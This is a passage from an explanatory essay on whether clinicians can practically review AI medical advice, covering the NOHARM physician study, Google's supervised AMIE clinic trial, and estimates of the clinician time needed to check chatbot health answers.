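Doctors can also fail by rejecting or ignoring correct AI advice. The best evidence comes from a randomised study in the NOHARM paper. Wu and colleagues asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for six cases each. For two cases they could use ordinary resources but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked.

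Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended an appropriate step that the physician then left out of the plan, which probably explains the gap. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's own scores in those chats, so the physicians had evidently thought of useful steps that the model missed.

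Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the assistant any messages, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case. Physicians who used AI did much better than those who didn't, but they may also have been more skilled or had easier cases, so the difference may not be due entirely to AI.

The study doesn't show why physicians left out good suggestions. They may have disagreed with them, forgotten them or thought them too obvious to write down, and the automated grader often counted an unstated step as missing. They may also have been biased against AI. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew that AI had written an answer rated it lower than those who didn't.

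The format of the AI's advice may matter as much as the doctor's attitude. Doctors in Biro and colleagues' study started with a finished draft and left most of its errors in, while those in Wu and colleagues' study started with a blank page and omitted many good suggestions. Perhaps doctors mostly keep the text they start with. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, but a trial could test it by giving doctors the same advice either as a draft or as a list of suggestions.

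Whether review helps depends on both the errors doctors fix and the ones they introduce. If 5 of 100 drafts are wrong and doctors correct a third of them, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment, review fixes about 1.7 drafts. If the doctors also make 2% of the 95 correct drafts worse, for example by cutting a useful warning, they spoil 1.9. Review would still be worthwhile if the errors they fixed were more serious than the ones they introduced, but a study that counted only the errors they caught would overstate the benefit of review.

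### Google's supervised clinic study

Brodeur and colleagues tested live supervision with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the study's publication in October.

Before an urgent care appointment, 100 patients described their problem to the AI system AMIE, which asked questions and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with a doctor. A physician watched each chat through screen sharing and had to stop it if someone was in immediate danger, the AI upset the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. A different doctor handled the appointment and received a transcript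 and a summary of the chat.

No supervisor had to stop a chat. Brodeur and colleagues' March preprint reports that supervisors added something three times, once to rule out an emergency by asking about symptoms, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. But Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

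Of the 100 patients, 98 also attended their appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of these cases. Doctors who were not told which treatment plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe as the clinic doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. The patients and clinic doctors never saw AMIE's plans.

The 90% figure may be slightly too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement, often that of a doctor who had access to AMIE's list. Some of the agreement could therefore reflect AMIE's influence on the doctor.

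The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients got better care, or got on better with their doctors, than they would have without AMIE. It also provides little evidence on whether live supervision works, because the supervisors had few errors to catch and nobody planted any. If a supervisor didn't interrupt a chat, it might have been safe, or the supervisor might have missed a problem. Other doctors later gave the conversations good ratings, which makes serious unnoticed failures less likely.

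Even if the supervisors missed nothing, 100 chats are too few to rule out rare dangers. By a rough calculation, zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also safer to advise than the general public. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded people who were pregnant or seeking help with their mental health. The patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they wrote.

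The second check, by the doctor at the appointment, did not always happen. Doctors completed surveys about 60 of the visits, and for 16 of them they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. For 33 of the other 44, they found it helpful.

Patients felt more positive about AI after the chat, and still did after their appointment. They answered the first follow-up survey after the supervisor had spoken to them, so the supervisor's reassurance may have contributed. Patients who carry this attitude over to unsupervised chatbots may trust them too much. However, fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy.

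### The time it would take to review everything

OpenAI's January figure was more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health, as Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported. Suppose each person asks one question and a clinician spends one minute on the answer:

230 million minutes ÷ 60 = 3.8 million hours a week

3.8 million hours ÷ 40 hours per clinician = about 96,000 full-time clinicians

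With OpenAI's more recent figure of 300 million people, the totals are 5 million hours and 125,000 clinicians. Almost every country is already short of primary care doctors. One minute may be enough to read a short answer, but not to look at the person's medical record or find out what they forgot to mention. At five minutes each, the original 230 million answers would need about 480,000 clinicians.

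The time spent per error caught depends on how common errors are and how many the reviewers notice:

Time per error caught = time per review ÷ (share of answers that are wrong × share of errors caught)

The table assumes one-minute reviews of 230 million answers and a catch rate of one third. The error rates are invented.

| Answers reviewed | Clinician hours a week | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|
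| All, if 5% are wrong | 3.8 million | 1 hour |
| All, if 1% are wrong | 3.8 million | 5 hours |
| The riskiest fifth, containing 80% of the errors, if 5% of all answers are wrong | 0.8 million | 15 minutes |

Reviewing every answer becomes harder to justify as models improve, because errors become rarer and clinicians spend more time finding each one. In this example, reviewing only the riskiest answers lets clinicians catch four times as many errors per hour, but it would still take about 19,000 clinicians for one company's chatbot.

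Review also causes delay. Many people use a chatbot because it answers immediately, including at night, and some would switch to an unreviewed one if they had to wait. For a suspected stroke or heart attack, waiting even 15 minutes for a doctor to approve the advice could do more harm than occasionally sending an ambulance unnecessarily.

### Where review is practical

Review fits best in clinics, where the number of patients is limited and a clinician already responsible for them can look at their records. Somebody has to reply when a patient writes to a clinic anyway, so checking an AI draft replaces some of the work of writing. The clinic still needs to give clinicians enough time to check the drafts properly.

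Prescriptions are well suited to review because the patient can't get the medicine until a clinician approves it. The clinician also has a specific drug to check against the patient's other drugs, allergies and kidney function. Review is less likely to catch omissions, because a doctor who checks whether a proposed drug is safe may not ask whether the patient needed a different drug or an urgent test.

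A service could also send high-risk cases to a clinician, but it would need a way to identify them. The model's confidence may be a poor guide. AMIE's confidence rose as its conversations went on, but Brodeur and colleagues found no link between its confidence and whether its diagnoses were right. A safer rule would be based on what the patient says. For instance, it would refer all questions about stopping a heart medicine, regardless of the model's confidence. The service should send patients with clear emergencies straight to emergency care.

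Clinicians could audit a sample of answers from large public chatbots. Checking 10,000 answers a week for five minutes each would take about 830 hours, or 21 full-time clinicians. They could find recurring faults, such as a missing warning about a common drug, and the developer could correct them for everyone. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move toward this kind of audit because clinicians can't keep checking every case. An audit would be too late to help people who had already followed the bad advice.

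Another AI model could check every answer before the user sees it. On NOHARM, this improved the advice when a strong model did the final review, and models did better reviewing another model's work than their own. But two models can miss the same error, and neither can examine the patient.

Most people who ask a public chatbot about a symptom at home get an answer that no clinician has checked. Doctors can still review some of this advice by asking patients at appointments what a chatbot has told them, but this would miss anyone the chatbot had persuaded to stay at home.
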